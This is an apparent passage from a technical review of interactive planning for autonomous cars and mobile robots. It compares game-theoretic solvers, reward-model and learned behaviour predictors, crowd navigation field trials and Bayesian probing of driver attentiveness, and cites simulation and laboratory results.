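A strategic planner looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps. It leaves out details such as tyre behaviour and describes the scene with four numbers: the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed, and the sideways position of each. It divides these into a grid of 226,800 states, then works backwards from the end of the five seconds to find the value of each state. The researchers computed these values in advance and stored them in a look-up table.

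A tactical planner then uses realistic car dynamics over the next half-second, in five steps, and adds the stored value V_R of the state it reaches:

R_R = Σ r_R(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t)) + V_R(x(M))

Here M is the last step of the short plan. The added value lets the car's plan account for the later benefit of pulling into the next lane now. It also helps with local optima, because the strategic planner compares all the states on its grid instead of following a gradient.

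In simulation, the tactical planner alone completed an easy merge, but slowly. In a harder merge, it passed the human driver but never moved in front of her, and in an overtaking task it accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. With the strategic value added, the car completed all three manoeuvres. While overtaking, it reached 39.94 metres per second, 4.94 above its target speed, so a designer would have to impose any speed limit separately.

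Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues also tested whether a longer horizon alone explained the improvement. They extended the tactical planner to two seconds and started its search from several manoeuvres. The planner no longer ran in real time, and the car still failed to overtake. When the human driver held a steady 24 metres per second, the planner kept predicting that she would speed up out of the car's way, and the car had to brake abruptly. The longer search did not correct the planner's mistaken assumption that she knew the car's plan seconds in advance.

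They also tested the influence term from Sadigh's gradient. In the hard merge, including it made the car move across before it had passed the human driver, and the cars collided. In other cases it either made no difference or made the car similarly aggressive. Since the term also takes much longer to compute, they left it out of their main tests. Their planner instead holds the driver's predicted response fixed while it improves the car's plan, then updates the predicted response, and repeats both steps until neither the plan nor the response changes.

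The cutting-in example shows why this makes the car less aggressive. Without the influence term, the search stops at u_R = 0.67, between the obstacle plan and the interactive one. That plan earns −0.22 if the driver responds and −0.56 if she holds her speed. The full interactive plan earns only 0.02 more if she responds and 0.12 less if she doesn't, so it is the better choice only if the probability that she responds is above about 0.85. A designer who is unsure of the driver model may reasonably accept the slightly worse optimum.

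The rationality coefficient β also affects how cautiously the car drives. In the strategic planner, the car overtook when β was 1 but stayed behind when β was below 0.3, because the model assigned more probability to dangerous responses at low β.

A longer horizon is not always better, either. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* that short horizons make a robot short-sighted, while long ones make it too cautious when people are unpredictable. Their learned policy chooses how far ahead an MPC planner looks, based on estimates of which pedestrians are cooperating. Compared with leading alternatives, their method improved the success rate by 6.8 per cent, halved collisions and cut travel time by 19 per cent. But it also keeps a smaller distance from cooperative people, so the choice of horizon may not account for all of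 the gain.

### Solvers for several people

The strategic grid is practical only with one human driver. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) plans among several people by looking for a solution near an initial guess instead of searching the whole space.

Their method simulates everyone's current strategy and approximates the game around the resulting paths. The approximation has linear dynamics and quadratic costs for each player, so a computer can find its equilibrium quickly. The method then moves everyone's strategy a small way towards that equilibrium and repeats the process. The steps have to be small because the approximation is accurate only near the current paths.

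For a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, their program found a solution in under a quarter of a second. They also ran it on a small wheeled robot crossing a room with two people. The robot replanned every quarter of a second, and each plan took less than 50 milliseconds. When one person unexpectedly turned sharply right, the next few plans steered the robot round her.

The solver's starting guess affects who gives way. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people changing places in a narrow hallway, starting the solver from 500 random sets of strategies. Most runs ended in one of three patterns, in which different people made room for the others. Six runs did not converge, and in five others people came within half a metre of each other, although the cost function penalised anything closer than one metre. All three patterns are plausible, but the robot's solver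 may settle on one while the people around it expect another. The method also assumes that everyone wants to avoid collisions, and the researchers note that this may make its plans less conservative than those of an ordinary planner.

A penalty for getting too close can also be hard to tune. If it is too small, the solver may accept a collision, and if it is too large, the calculation becomes slow or unstable. Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021), in *ALGAMES*, instead impose collision avoidance as a constraint and adjust the penalties automatically. Their solver looks for a Nash equilibrium by finding paths on which no player can gain from a small change. They compared it with the 2019 method on simulated traffic, planning five seconds ahead:

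| Scenario | Players | ALGAMES | 2019 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp merge | 2 | 38 ms | 104 ms |
| Ramp merge | 3 | 89 ms | 197 ms |
| Ramp merge | 4 | 860 ms | 705 ms |
| Intersection | 2 | 50 ms | 752 ms |
| Intersection | 3 | 116 ms | 362 ms |
| Intersection | 4 | 509 ms | 1,905 ms |

Updating an existing plan is faster than making a new one. In repeated planning, ALGAMES averaged 14 milliseconds per update on the ramp and 15 at the intersection. The standard deviations were 72 and 66 milliseconds, so some updates must have taken far longer than average. Traffic keeps moving during these slow updates, so a car needs a fallback.

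The solver converged in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 ramp merges with slightly varied starting positions. The failures typically began with an initial guess in which one car drove through another, and the solver could not separate them. Le Cleac'h and colleagues assume the car already has good estimates of every other driver's objective, so these figures measure computing speed, not how well the plans would work with real people.

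They prefer a Nash equilibrium to a leader-follower model partly because a leader can leave all the collision avoidance to the follower. In the cutting-in example, a robot whose reward had no crowding term would choose a full merge, u_R = 1, and leave the driver to brake by 0.5. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, considers leader-follower models more natural when one road user clearly commits first, and equilibrium models closer to situations where both negotiate at once.

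### Recent leader-follower solvers for cars

*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), another survey, notes that solving the nested problem in real time can be computationally challenging. Engineers can make the problem easier by limiting what each side chooses. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) does this for overtaking. The robot car plans its sideways movement and predicts only how the human driver will change speed in response, which makes the problem small enough to solve in real time.

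If each side has only a few options, the computer can try every combination. The planner in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), tested on small-scale cars at an intersection, finds the follower's best reply to each action the leader could take, then picks the leader's action that works out best. This method needs no derivatives and cannot get stuck on a local optimum among the listed actions. With ten possible accelerations for each car, it simulates 100 combinations. Every further step in the plan would multiply that number by 100, so the method suits simple choices such as whether to speed up or wait.

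Gradient methods for computing continuous plans may diverge, cycle, or stop at a point that is not a solution. *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm* (2026) presents an algorithm that also uses the curvature of both players' objectives to reject false solutions, since a slope of zero can mark a minimum as well as a maximum. In 500 randomised trials, it always reached a valid local solution, taking a median of 26 iterations compared with 456 for the closest fully reliable alternatives. A local solution may not be the best one, and the result concerns mathematical games, not encounters with people.

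### Crowd planners with people's responses as constraints

Simple implicit differentiation does not work in the cutting-in example because of the braking limit, but a planner can handle the limit by adding the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for the driver's best response as constraints in its own problem. Under these conditions, either she brakes by less than 0.3 and the slope of her reward is zero, or she brakes by exactly 0.3 and would brake harder if she could. The solver then chooses u_R and u_H together, subject to these constraints, and finds the correct plan of 0.65.

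The planner described by Samavi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *SICNav*, the one behind the field tests mentioned earlier, applies this idea to crowds. It models pedestrians with a rule called Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), in which each person picks the velocity closest to the one she would prefer, among those that avoid collisions:

min over v of ‖v − v_pref‖², subject to limits on speed and collisions

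This is a very simple agent model. The person's reward is −‖v − v_pref‖², she looks only one step ahead, and the robot learns no individual weights. The model's advantage is that her problem has only one optimum, so the KKT conditions always identify her true best response within the model.

The robot's optimization problem can still have several local optima. Samavi and colleagues start the first search from a plan in which the robot follows a version of the same rule as the pedestrians, and start later searches from the previous plan. If the solver cannot find anything better, the robot carries out the starting plan.

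The researchers tested SICNav in a simulated corridor where everyone had to pass through a doorway one metre wide. With three simulated people, the robot averaged 4.4 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 7.1 seconds for the same MPC planner with constant-velocity forecasts. The simulated people followed ORCA exactly, which favours SICNav because it assumes they do. When the researchers switched them to a different rule, the times were 4.8 and 6.3 seconds, so the benefit was smaller but did not depend on a perfect model.

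In 80 laboratory runs with one to three real people, the robot also took more direct routes when there was more than one person. It strayed from the shortest path by an average of 0.13 metres with two people and 0.17 with three, compared with 0.30 and 0.27 for the constant-velocity planner. The safety results were mixed:

| People in the room | Average time too close, SICNav | Average time too close, constant velocity |
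|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 s | 0.00 s |
| 2 | 0.38 s | 0.26 s |
| 3 | 0.36 s | 0.77 s |

"Too close" means the robot's body was within 0.35 metres of a person's centre. SICNav did better only with three people, which suggests its advantage may be limited to more crowded spaces.

In another demonstration, two people deliberately walked straight at the robot, and SICNav kept predicting that they would go round it. Replanning ten times a second compensated for this wrong model of their behaviour. The robot backed away each time and continued once they stopped, although it also needed space behind it.

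ORCA needs an estimate of where each person is heading, and the original planner assumed that each person would keep their current velocity. In *SICNav-Diffusion*, Samavi, Lem and colleagues (2025) replace this assumption with a neural network that generates several possible futures for the whole group. ORCA then adjusts those futures so that nobody collides, while the planner finds the combination of forecast and robot plan that best serves its objective. They tested the method in 240 laboratory runs and over more than 8 kilometres outdoors. A possible weakness is that the planner may favour a forecast that allows a better robot plan over an equally likely one that does not. For example, if a woman might step left or right and the robot could take a better path if she went left, its plan may depend on her doing so.

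The trial reported in *Deploying SICNav in the Field* shows that running such a planner outside the laboratory still takes a lot of engineering. The robot covered 6.73 kilometres on and around a Munich university campus in 1 hour and 51 minutes. The planner took 0.10 to 0.11 seconds on average to compute a plan, depending on the area. To keep the time this low, it modelled the responses of only the two people the robot would reach soonest and treated everyone else as a stationary obstacle.

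Operators took over 49 times, or about once every 137 metres. More than half of the takeovers happened on pavements. The researchers think this was mainly because the robot could not detect downward steps and sometimes tried to drive off the edge. Better predictions of people would not have prevented takeovers with that cause. The trial showed that a robot can solve the nested problem fast enough to move among pedestrians, but it had no comparison planner, so it did not measure how much the predicted responses helped.

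## Comparing the reward model with a direct predictor of behaviour

A controller needs to know how the driver will respond to each plan, but it doesn't need to know why. In the cutting-in example, the robot used only the formula u_H* = −u_R/2. An engineer who had recorded enough drivers could have fitted that line to their braking without giving them a reward function. A *direct predictor* does this on a larger scale, usually with a neural network g:

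û_H = g(h, x, u_R)

where h is the recent history of both cars. The planner uses û_H in place of the best response and searches for u_R as before.

The engineer can also leave out the prediction. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, and an algorithm makes those that led to high reward more likely. This produces a policy that turns sensor readings directly into u_R. The robot still needs to practise with people, who are usually simulated because its early attempts are dangerous. Building the simulator still requires a model of people.

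### Merging ahead of a driver to pass two lorries

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares all three approaches to human-robot interaction (HRI) on one task. The robot car is in the middle lane of three, with lorries ahead of it in the middle and right lanes. A human driver starts behind it, in the left or middle lane. The robot gets the most reward by moving into the left lane in front of her, which works only if she makes room. If it waits for her to pass, it makes less progress.

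In every experiment, the "human" was a simulated driver. It planned five steps ahead using features much like Sadigh's, with weights the researchers tuned by hand until the driving looked natural. It was also given the robot's plan. At first, then, it matched the reward model's assumptions exactly, so the robot only had to learn the weights by IRL. The reward model and the predictors were all first trained on recordings of the simulated driver alone on the road.

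| Method | Further data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Robot driving near the human at constant velocity | Merged ahead from the start, then improved |
| Predictor, fixed data | The same | Let the human pass, did not improve |
| Predictor, own data | Encounters gathered while using the predictor | Let the human pass, did not improve |
| Predictor, ideal data | Also encounters in which the robot planned with the true human model | Improved, with about ten times the data |
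| Model-free policy | Trial and error | Never came close, with several orders of magnitude more data |

The predictors failed because the simulated driver had nothing to respond to when it was alone. Changing u_R barely changed the predicted u_H, so the influence term was close to zero and the planner calculated no benefit from merging. Gathering more data with this planner did not help, because the robot never merged ahead and so never recorded the human making room.

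With ideal data, the robot did have such recordings. Swamy and colleagues write that it then matched the reward model but on average still let the human pass first, so it may have matched the reward without learning the manoeuvre.

The reward model's early success is less impressive than it looks. The model predicted that the human would make room because it put a nonzero weight on avoiding other cars, but recordings from an empty road contain almost no information about that weight. The researchers acknowledge that the reward model would have done no better than the predictors if it had started from a different point and the later data had contained no influence.

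### When the simulated driver breaks the assumptions

The researchers then changed the simulated driver in eight ways. One version had blind spots, one looked only one step ahead, and one swerved away as soon as the robot angled towards its lane. Another could accelerate and turn only half as hard. A panicking version stopped whenever a car was less than two lengths behind it, and an aggressive one tried to stay just in front of the robot.

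The reward model still did better when data were scarce. The predictors caught up in most cases but never overtook it, even when they had data from the right situations. Its advantage came from a wrong prediction. It expected the aggressive driver to slow down, so the robot merged ahead, which earned more reward over the whole drive than waiting.

A wrong prediction can help by compensating for a short planning horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging ahead of the aggressive driver loses the robot 3 points for crowding, gains it 2 for progress within the horizon and gains it 4 more afterwards. With an accurate prediction, the planner values the merge at −1 and waits instead, which scores 0. If the reward model puts the crowding penalty at only 1, the planner values the merge at +1 and goes ahead, for a true total of 3. If the merge gained nothing later, the same error would lose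 the robot a point. With a longer horizon, the planner would also merge when given the accurate prediction.

Whether that merge was a good decision also depends on the reward the researchers gave the robot. A designer who cared more about not cutting in on aggressive drivers might have preferred the robot that waited.

The reward model also tended to do better when the robot learned from the original driver and then encountered a changed one, though some of the changes slowed the driver down, which made merging easier. In an earlier version of the study, the robot came up behind the human's car to make it move over, and most wrong predictions still led to the correct plan. Swamy and colleagues expect direct predictors to do better in general once they have enough of the right data. Their results are good evidence that a predictor needs examples of strong influence, but they don't show which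 model would work better with real drivers.

### Errors that appear once the robot acts

The predictor trained on fixed data suffered from *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the robot uses the model. The robot's planner can cause this shift by choosing plans that are absent from the training data.

Errors can also build on one another. Suppose a predictor errs with probability at most ε at each step while the situation resembles its training data, but after one error it may get every later step wrong. An error at step t then spoils up to T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

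ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.01, this is 0.55 over 10 steps and 2.1 over 20. If errors did not spread, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. Swamy and colleagues cite this growth with T² as a reason to gather data with the robot's own planner. Replanning limits the effect of these errors, but it cannot make up for the missing recordings of merges.

A planner also tends to find plans that look good only because the prediction is wrong. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, measured this effect in simulated traffic. Their planner predicts other drivers' responses to five rough plans, then refines each plan while keeping the predicted responses fixed, with a penalty for straying from the rough version. Without the penalty, the car made more progress but left less time before a possible collision. Its score for time to collision fell by 6.3 points on a set of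 hard scenes and by 6.7 on lane changes.

Recordings of real drivers also show that a direct predictor can perform badly in unfamiliar situations. In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) trained a neural network and a reward model on the same recordings. They then changed the test conditions and measured the average prediction error in metres over the next 30 time steps.

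| Change at test time | Network, before and after | Reward model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| New exits from a roundabout | 0.53, 2.96 | 0.72, 0.80 |
| New roads | 0.37, 1.69 | 0.82, 1.06 |
| Noisy measurements | 0.36, 7.09 | 0.82, 1.04 |

The network was clearly better in familiar conditions. At the new exits, it sometimes predicted that cars would turn sharply towards the exit in its training data, or drive through obstacles. The reward model avoided most of these mistakes because it had features for progress and collisions. However, it lacked features for some of the things drivers care about, and its predictions followed the map even where the map was wrong.

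Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier to spot bad predictions, such as paths that left the road, and switched to the reward model when the classifier found one. The combination had an error of 0.68 metres at the new exits, lower than either model alone, and kept most of the network's advantage in familiar conditions. This supports keeping a reward model as a fallback. However, the network was basic even for 2021, it had only 1,948 training examples in the roundabout test, and both models were told which route each car would follow. The study measured only forecasting errors, and no robot acted on the forecasts.

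### Observing a merge and causing one

More recordings don't help if they measure the wrong thing. Suppose half of drivers yield to a merging car and half do not. Merging drivers can often tell which is which, perhaps from a glance or a slight slowing, so they merge in 90 per cent of encounters with yielders and 10 per cent of encounters with the others.

In 1,000 encounters, that makes 450 merges in front of yielders and 50 in front of the rest, so yielding follows 90 per cent of recorded merges. If a robot merges regardless of the driver's type, only 50 per cent will yield. In the notation of causal inference,

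P(yield | merge) = 0.9, but P(yield | do(merge)) = 0.5

where do(merge) means that the robot makes the merge happen, whatever the driver is like. In the earlier merging game, merging was worthwhile only if the driver yielded with probability above 0.79. A robot that relied on the recorded frequency would merge and expect 1.7 points on average, but it would actually get −3.5.

The difference disappears if the predictor's inputs include the glance or the slowing, because it can then make separate predictions for the two types. An engineer could also have the car begin merges at times chosen without regard to the driver, while leaving it room to pull back. A reward model fitted to the same recordings is no safer, because IRL would attribute the frequent yielding to a strong wish for clearance. Sadigh's training data avoided this particular bias because the surrounding cars followed fixed routes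 whatever the driver did.

A forecast that takes the robot's plan as an input is usually called *conditional behaviour prediction*. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) frames the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" But Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) show in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that such a model may predict the other driver's behaviour as if that driver knew the plan in advance. In recordings, a car may cross a junction at full speed because the other driver has already started to yield. A network that receives the car's whole path can use the end of it to infer what the other driver did earlier.

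A simulation illustrates this with two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, but the robot plans to accelerate hard. The conditional distribution predicts that the human always yields and the cars never collide. In 10,000 runs of the plan, the human sometimes kept going, and otherwise often braked much later than predicted. Sadigh's best-response model also assumes that the driver knows the plan, but its designer chose that assumption deliberately.

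Using real driving data, Tang and colleagues found the same problem in Trajectron++, a published predictor. The robot's movements between two and six seconds ahead affected the forecast for the first two seconds, although real drivers could not have based their actions on movements that had not happened yet. When the researchers blocked this shortcut, this influence almost vanished. But on one standard accuracy measure, knowing the robot's path improved the forecasts by 13.4 per cent with the shortcut and only 4.8 per cent without it. Ranking predictors by that measure would favour the version that is less suitable for planning. Blocking the shortcut also does not correct for differences between drivers that the recordings leave out.

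### Planners from 2025 and 2026

INTERACT avoids the shortcut because its predictor generates everyone's movements half a second at a time. At each step, the software replaces the robot's predicted movement with the planned one, so the other cars can respond only to what the robot has done so far.

This conditioning matters most when the robot needs others to make room. On 30 lane changes in traffic, the planner scored 89.07 out of 100 with conditioned forecasts, 85.28 with constant-velocity forecasts, and 84.71 with learned forecasts that did not account for the robot's plan. On the broader set of hard scenes, these learned forecasts did as well as the conditioned ones.

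Some planners use *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible trajectory is left. Different noise produces different trajectories, so the model can represent a driver who might either brake or speed up. It can also generate the robot's movement together with everyone else's. The robot then risks relying on others to follow their part of a joint plan.

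Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, combine a direct predictor with a reward model in a planner called BIBeR. The network proposes five paths for each nearby road user, with a probability for each. A hand-written reward then scores every path for collisions, progress and comfort against what the others might do, and the planner updates the path's weight w:

w ← w · exp(c · R)

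One round of the update is the noisy-rationality formula, with the network's forecast as the starting point and the confidence c in place of β. If the network gives a driver a 30 per cent chance of braking, and braking scores 2 points more than continuing once the robot merges, the chance rises to 76 per cent at c = 1. The planner repeats the update ten times for every road user, including the robot. The update only changes the probabilities of the network's five paths, so it cannot add a response that is missing from them.

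The table shows scores from the nuPlan driving simulator, which combine safety, progress and comfort. The difficult scenes include jaywalkers and accident sites.

| Planner | Treatment of other road users | Routine scenes | Difficult scenes | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Constant velocity | 92.12 | 41.88 | 61.55 |
| SPDM | Constant velocity, with a wider choice of robot plans | 92.72 | 63.66 | 84.07 |
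| DiffusionPlanner | Diffusion model trained on recorded driving | 82.80 | 25.76 | 25.96 |
| BIBeR-CV | Learned forecasts adjusted by a game | 92.75 | 60.05 | 84.53 |
| INTERACT | Predictor conditioned on the robot's plan | 93.18 | 58.29 | 89.07 |
| TerraZero | No explicit forecast | 94.19 | 70.87 | not given |

SPDM's score on difficult scenes comes from the setting that worked best on those scenes, which lowered its score on routine scenes to 91.60. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. SPDM adds that ability, which accounts for most of the improvement in the last column. BIBeR-CV chooses from SPDM's plans, and adding the game gained only another 0.46 points.

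However, the simulated traffic in these tests follows a simple formula for speed and following distance. When the researchers replaced the formula with a network trained on human driving, BIBeR scored 70.03 on the lane changes and SPDM scored 63.40. On routine scenes, SPDM scored slightly higher, with 88.53 to BIBeR's 87.36. The value of predicting other drivers' responses therefore depends on how realistically the simulated drivers respond.

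DiffusionPlanner learned to drive by imitation, and most recorded driving consists of staying in a lane, so its low scores are not evidence against diffusion models in general.

### Policies learned by practising with simulated drivers

TerraZero, the planner with the highest routine score, uses Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that did worst in the 2019 comparison. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026, *TerraZero*) could give the algorithm far more practice because their simulator runs 1.3 million steps per second on one processor, counting each road user's steps separately. The policy learns by *self-play*, driving among copies of itself and scripted road users, without recordings of human driving.

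Part of its advantage may come from training on scripted traffic that includes cars following the same formula as those in the benchmark. On a larger set of 335 difficult scenes, it scored 71.31 and INTERACT scored 79.11.

Learning to drive well is different from learning how people drive. Wu and colleagues also used self-play policies to simulate recorded traffic. For vehicles, the closest simulated path was on average 6.07 metres from the real one, compared with 1.47 metres for a model trained directly on recordings. But the self-play policies had far fewer collisions.

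In self-play, each simulated driver learns to maximise a reward, and the software varies the reward's weights between episodes. The assumption that drivers pursue rewards has therefore moved from the car's planner to its training environment.

A planner trained in simulation also depends on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) benchmarks learned traffic models, whose performance differed greatly depending on which road users the researchers counted. The researchers did not test how unrealistic drivers affect a planner, but they believe that a planner trained among them may learn to avoid interactions or drive too cautiously.

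Some carmakers train a *world model*, a network that learns how whole scenes develop. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes one that encodes camera images into a compact summary, which a second network uses to produce candidate paths for the next four seconds. Its planning test uses NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other road users do not react to the car, as with replayed crowds. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, argues that claims about driving with such models need closed-loop tests.

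### Where agent models remain

Agent models are still common where the planner must search over the robot's actions in detail. Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, note that large predictors are hard to combine with the gradient-based solvers used for MPC. They instead write a control rule for each of a few decisions, such as braking or driving on, and learn only how likely each decision is in a given state. Their two-decision example uses the same kind of formula as noisy rationality, so it could be called either a direct predictor or a small agent model.

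*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) models the interaction as an explicit game in which the person can switch between leading and following. The robot's plan can change her role, and therefore her predicted behaviour. The model has far fewer unknowns than a large network, but it can represent only behaviour that fits one of the two roles.

A mobile robot may also need to predict how people will respond when it departs from its original plan. *CARE* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that carries a load while a person walks ahead to guide it. If the person can fit through a gap but the robot can't, the robot has to go round, and the person may slow down or wait. The controller converts each proposed movement into one the robot can carry out before predicting the person's response. Otherwise, it might predict the response to a movement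 that an obstacle check later replaces. A car has the same problem if its safety software can override its planner.

To predict what the driver in the next lane will do, an engineer with many varied recordings has good reason to start with a direct predictor and keep a reward model for unfamiliar situations. If she has few examples of people responding to robots, the reward model is a more promising start, though the evidence comes mainly from simulated drivers. None of these studies compares a learned reward model with a modern conditioned predictor while real people respond to the robot.

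For the passenger, a direct predictor cannot replace the reward model, because how she drives may not be how she wants to be driven.

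## Updating the model from what the person does during the interaction

Recordings made before an encounter describe other drivers, or the same driver on another day. Sadigh points out that some people drive more defensively than her learned model predicts, while others would not brake for a car merging in front of them. A person's driving can also change within minutes if she picks up her phone. A robot with a single fixed θ will therefore mispredict many of the people it meets, however well that θ fits the recordings.

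The robot can instead keep a belief b(θ) over several possible drivers and revise it after each action by Bayes' rule:

b_new(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R; θ)

The symbol ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so they add up to 1. The last factor is the noisy-rationality formula, so values of θ that made the observed action likely gain probability and the others lose it.

Suppose the robot car starts with a model in which the driver beside it is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. While the car stays in its own lane, attentive drivers brake with probability 0.55 and distracted ones with probability 0.45. If she brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises only to 55 per cent. Seven such observations in a row, if independent, would raise it to 80 per cent, but by then the chance to merge may have gone.

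The rule can only shift the robot's belief among the types of driver on its list. If the list contains only attentive and distracted drivers and the person is learning to drive, the robot will still come to believe she is one of the two. This is one reason why Fisac and colleagues also update β as a measure of how well the model fits.

### Why exact planning is intractable

The best plan depends on what the robot will find out later. Edging over now may be worthwhile only because the robot can then use the driver's response to decide whether to complete the merge. The problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden.

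To find the best plan exactly, the robot would have to consider every action it might take, every way the person might respond, how each response would change its belief about the person, and the best action from there. With ten possible actions and two possible responses, each step multiplies the number of cases by 20, so planning ten steps ahead involves about ten trillion cases. Real steering and acceleration are continuous, which makes the problem even harder.

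The robot's computation grows with the number of possible drivers. Sadigh's driver model has five weights, and allowing ten values for each would give 100,000 candidates. The robot would need to compute each candidate's best response to every plan it considered. Sadigh proposes using IRL to group drivers into a few clusters before the encounter, so that the robot only has to infer which cluster the driver belongs to. Her experiments used two types, attentive and distracted, so the robot's belief is a single probability and it solves two best-response problems per plan.

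Having few types makes the belief easy to update, but the robot still cannot examine every sequence of actions and responses. Many planners avoid having to do so by planning as if the current belief would never improve. They still update the belief from what the driver does, but they never choose actions to find out more about the driver.

### Probing

Sadigh's alternative is to reward the robot directly for becoming more certain. She measures uncertainty by entropy,

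H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

which is 1 bit for a 50–50 belief between two types and zero when the robot is sure. The robot's reward becomes

r_R + λ · (H(b) − H(b_new))

where λ sets how much ordinary reward the robot will give up for each bit of information. It computes the average of this reward over the driver types in its belief, using each type's predicted response to the plan.

In the example, the car could nudge towards the driver's lane. An attentive driver would then brake with probability 0.9, but a distracted one with probability 0.2.

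| Car's action | Expected information | Belief "attentive" if she brakes | If she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.01 bits | 55% | 45% |
| Nudges towards her lane | 0.40 bits | 82% | 11% |

The nudge is informative because the two types respond to it so differently. If nudging lowers the car's ordinary reward by 0.5 points, the car will nudge only if λ is above about 1.3. Sadigh chose λ by experiment.

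### The 2016 probing study

Sadigh and colleagues first published this method in 2016 and tested it in three driving scenarios. In the active condition, the car's reward included the information term, and the car nudged into the driver's lane on a highway, braked lightly in front of her, or inched forward at an intersection. In the passive condition, the car updated its belief in the same way but had no reward for information.

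When simulated drivers behaved exactly as the model assumed, the active car estimated their attentiveness more accurately than the passive car in every case. The passive car sometimes classed distracted drivers as attentive, or attentive drivers as distracted.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in the simulator, with instructions to watch the road in some runs and play a phone game in others. Averaged over both versions of the car, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active car's estimates were more accurate than the passive car's for both kinds of driver, and all these differences were significant (p < 0.0001). However, the analysis included estimates from successive moments of the same drive, which are far from independent, so the small p-values are weaker evidence about other drivers than they appear.

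The test was also easier than real traffic because every participant was supposed to match one of the car's two types. It measured how accurate the car's belief was, not whether the car drove better as a result. Sadigh doesn't claim that the method solves the full planning problem better than competing methods.

The car changed its behaviour in response to what it learned. When the driver was distracted, the car returned to its own lane on the highway, braked less hard in front of her, and stopped or backed up at the intersection. But Sadigh admits that the car's basic reward, which balanced safety against reaching a goal, was insufficient. The car sometimes got dangerously close to the human's vehicle, collided with it, or left the road.

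Probing a driver to find out whether she is paying attention poses a serious safety problem. The car learns most from manoeuvres that an attentive driver has to react to, and those are the most dangerous if she is distracted. The λ term in the car's reward favours gaining information without accounting for this risk, so the rest of the reward has to keep the car at a safe distance. Whether it is fair to test drivers who never agreed to it is a separate question.

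In another simulation, the car used a gentler probe to find out whether a driver wanted to move into its lane. It made room by slowing down and shifting away from her. If she wanted to merge, she then started to move over, and she completed the merge sooner than with the passive car, although the robot's reward included nothing for helping her.

### How much the information is worth

Information is useful only if it could change what the robot does. Suppose merging gains the car 3 points if the driver is attentive and loses it 10 if she is distracted, while waiting scores 0. If the car puts the chance that she is attentive at 50 per cent, merging would average −3.5 points, so the car waits. If it nudges first and she brakes, that chance rises to 82 per cent and merging would average 0.64 points. She brakes in 55 per cent of cases, so the information from the nudge adds 0.35 points on average,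 and the car should nudge only if doing so loses fewer points than that.

Now suppose that merging in front of a distracted driver loses 20 points. Even at 82 per cent, the car should wait. A single nudge is then worth nothing, but a robot with a fixed λ would value it as highly as before because it still yields 0.40 bits. Two nudges might be worthwhile, because the belief would rise to 95 per cent if the driver braked both times. A planner therefore has to look several observations ahead to value a probe.

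Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, approximate this calculation without an information term or λ. Their planner builds a tree of possible futures from a small sample of driver types and responses. The planner updates the belief at each branch and can choose different later actions on different branches, so an early probe scores well only if it leads to better driving afterwards. The tree stops branching after a few steps to limit the computation.

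In simulated driving, Hu and Fisac compared this planner with one that used Sadigh's information term and a carefully tuned λ. Both had few collisions, but the planner with λ consistently did worse on the car's overall objective. In one run, a driver's hidden lane preference changed after six seconds. Hu and Fisac's car swerved and avoided her, while the cars using the three planners that did not seek information all collided.

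Their planner was about as fast as the one with λ, but neither ran in real time. Each plan took almost half a second on average, while the simulation advanced in steps of 0.2 seconds. With three people in the scene, a plan took four seconds.

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, keep a hand-set weight but make probing fade as the belief sharpens. They define *clarity* as

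c = 1 / (1 + variance of the belief about θ)

and penalise the car by an amount proportional to 1 − c. If the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the penalty falls by more than half, so there is less to gain from further probing. The car also keeps an extra safety margin proportional to the variance, which makes it most careful when it knows least about the driver.

They ran 500 simulated lane merges with each planner, including their own versions of the two earlier methods:

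| Planner | Successful merges | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 94.6% | 6 | 5.97 s |
| Sampling-based planner that learns driver parameters | 92.6% | 7 | 5.50 s |
| Hu and Fisac | 91.4% | 8 | 5.73 s |
| Sadigh's information term | 86.6% | 15 | 5.72 s |

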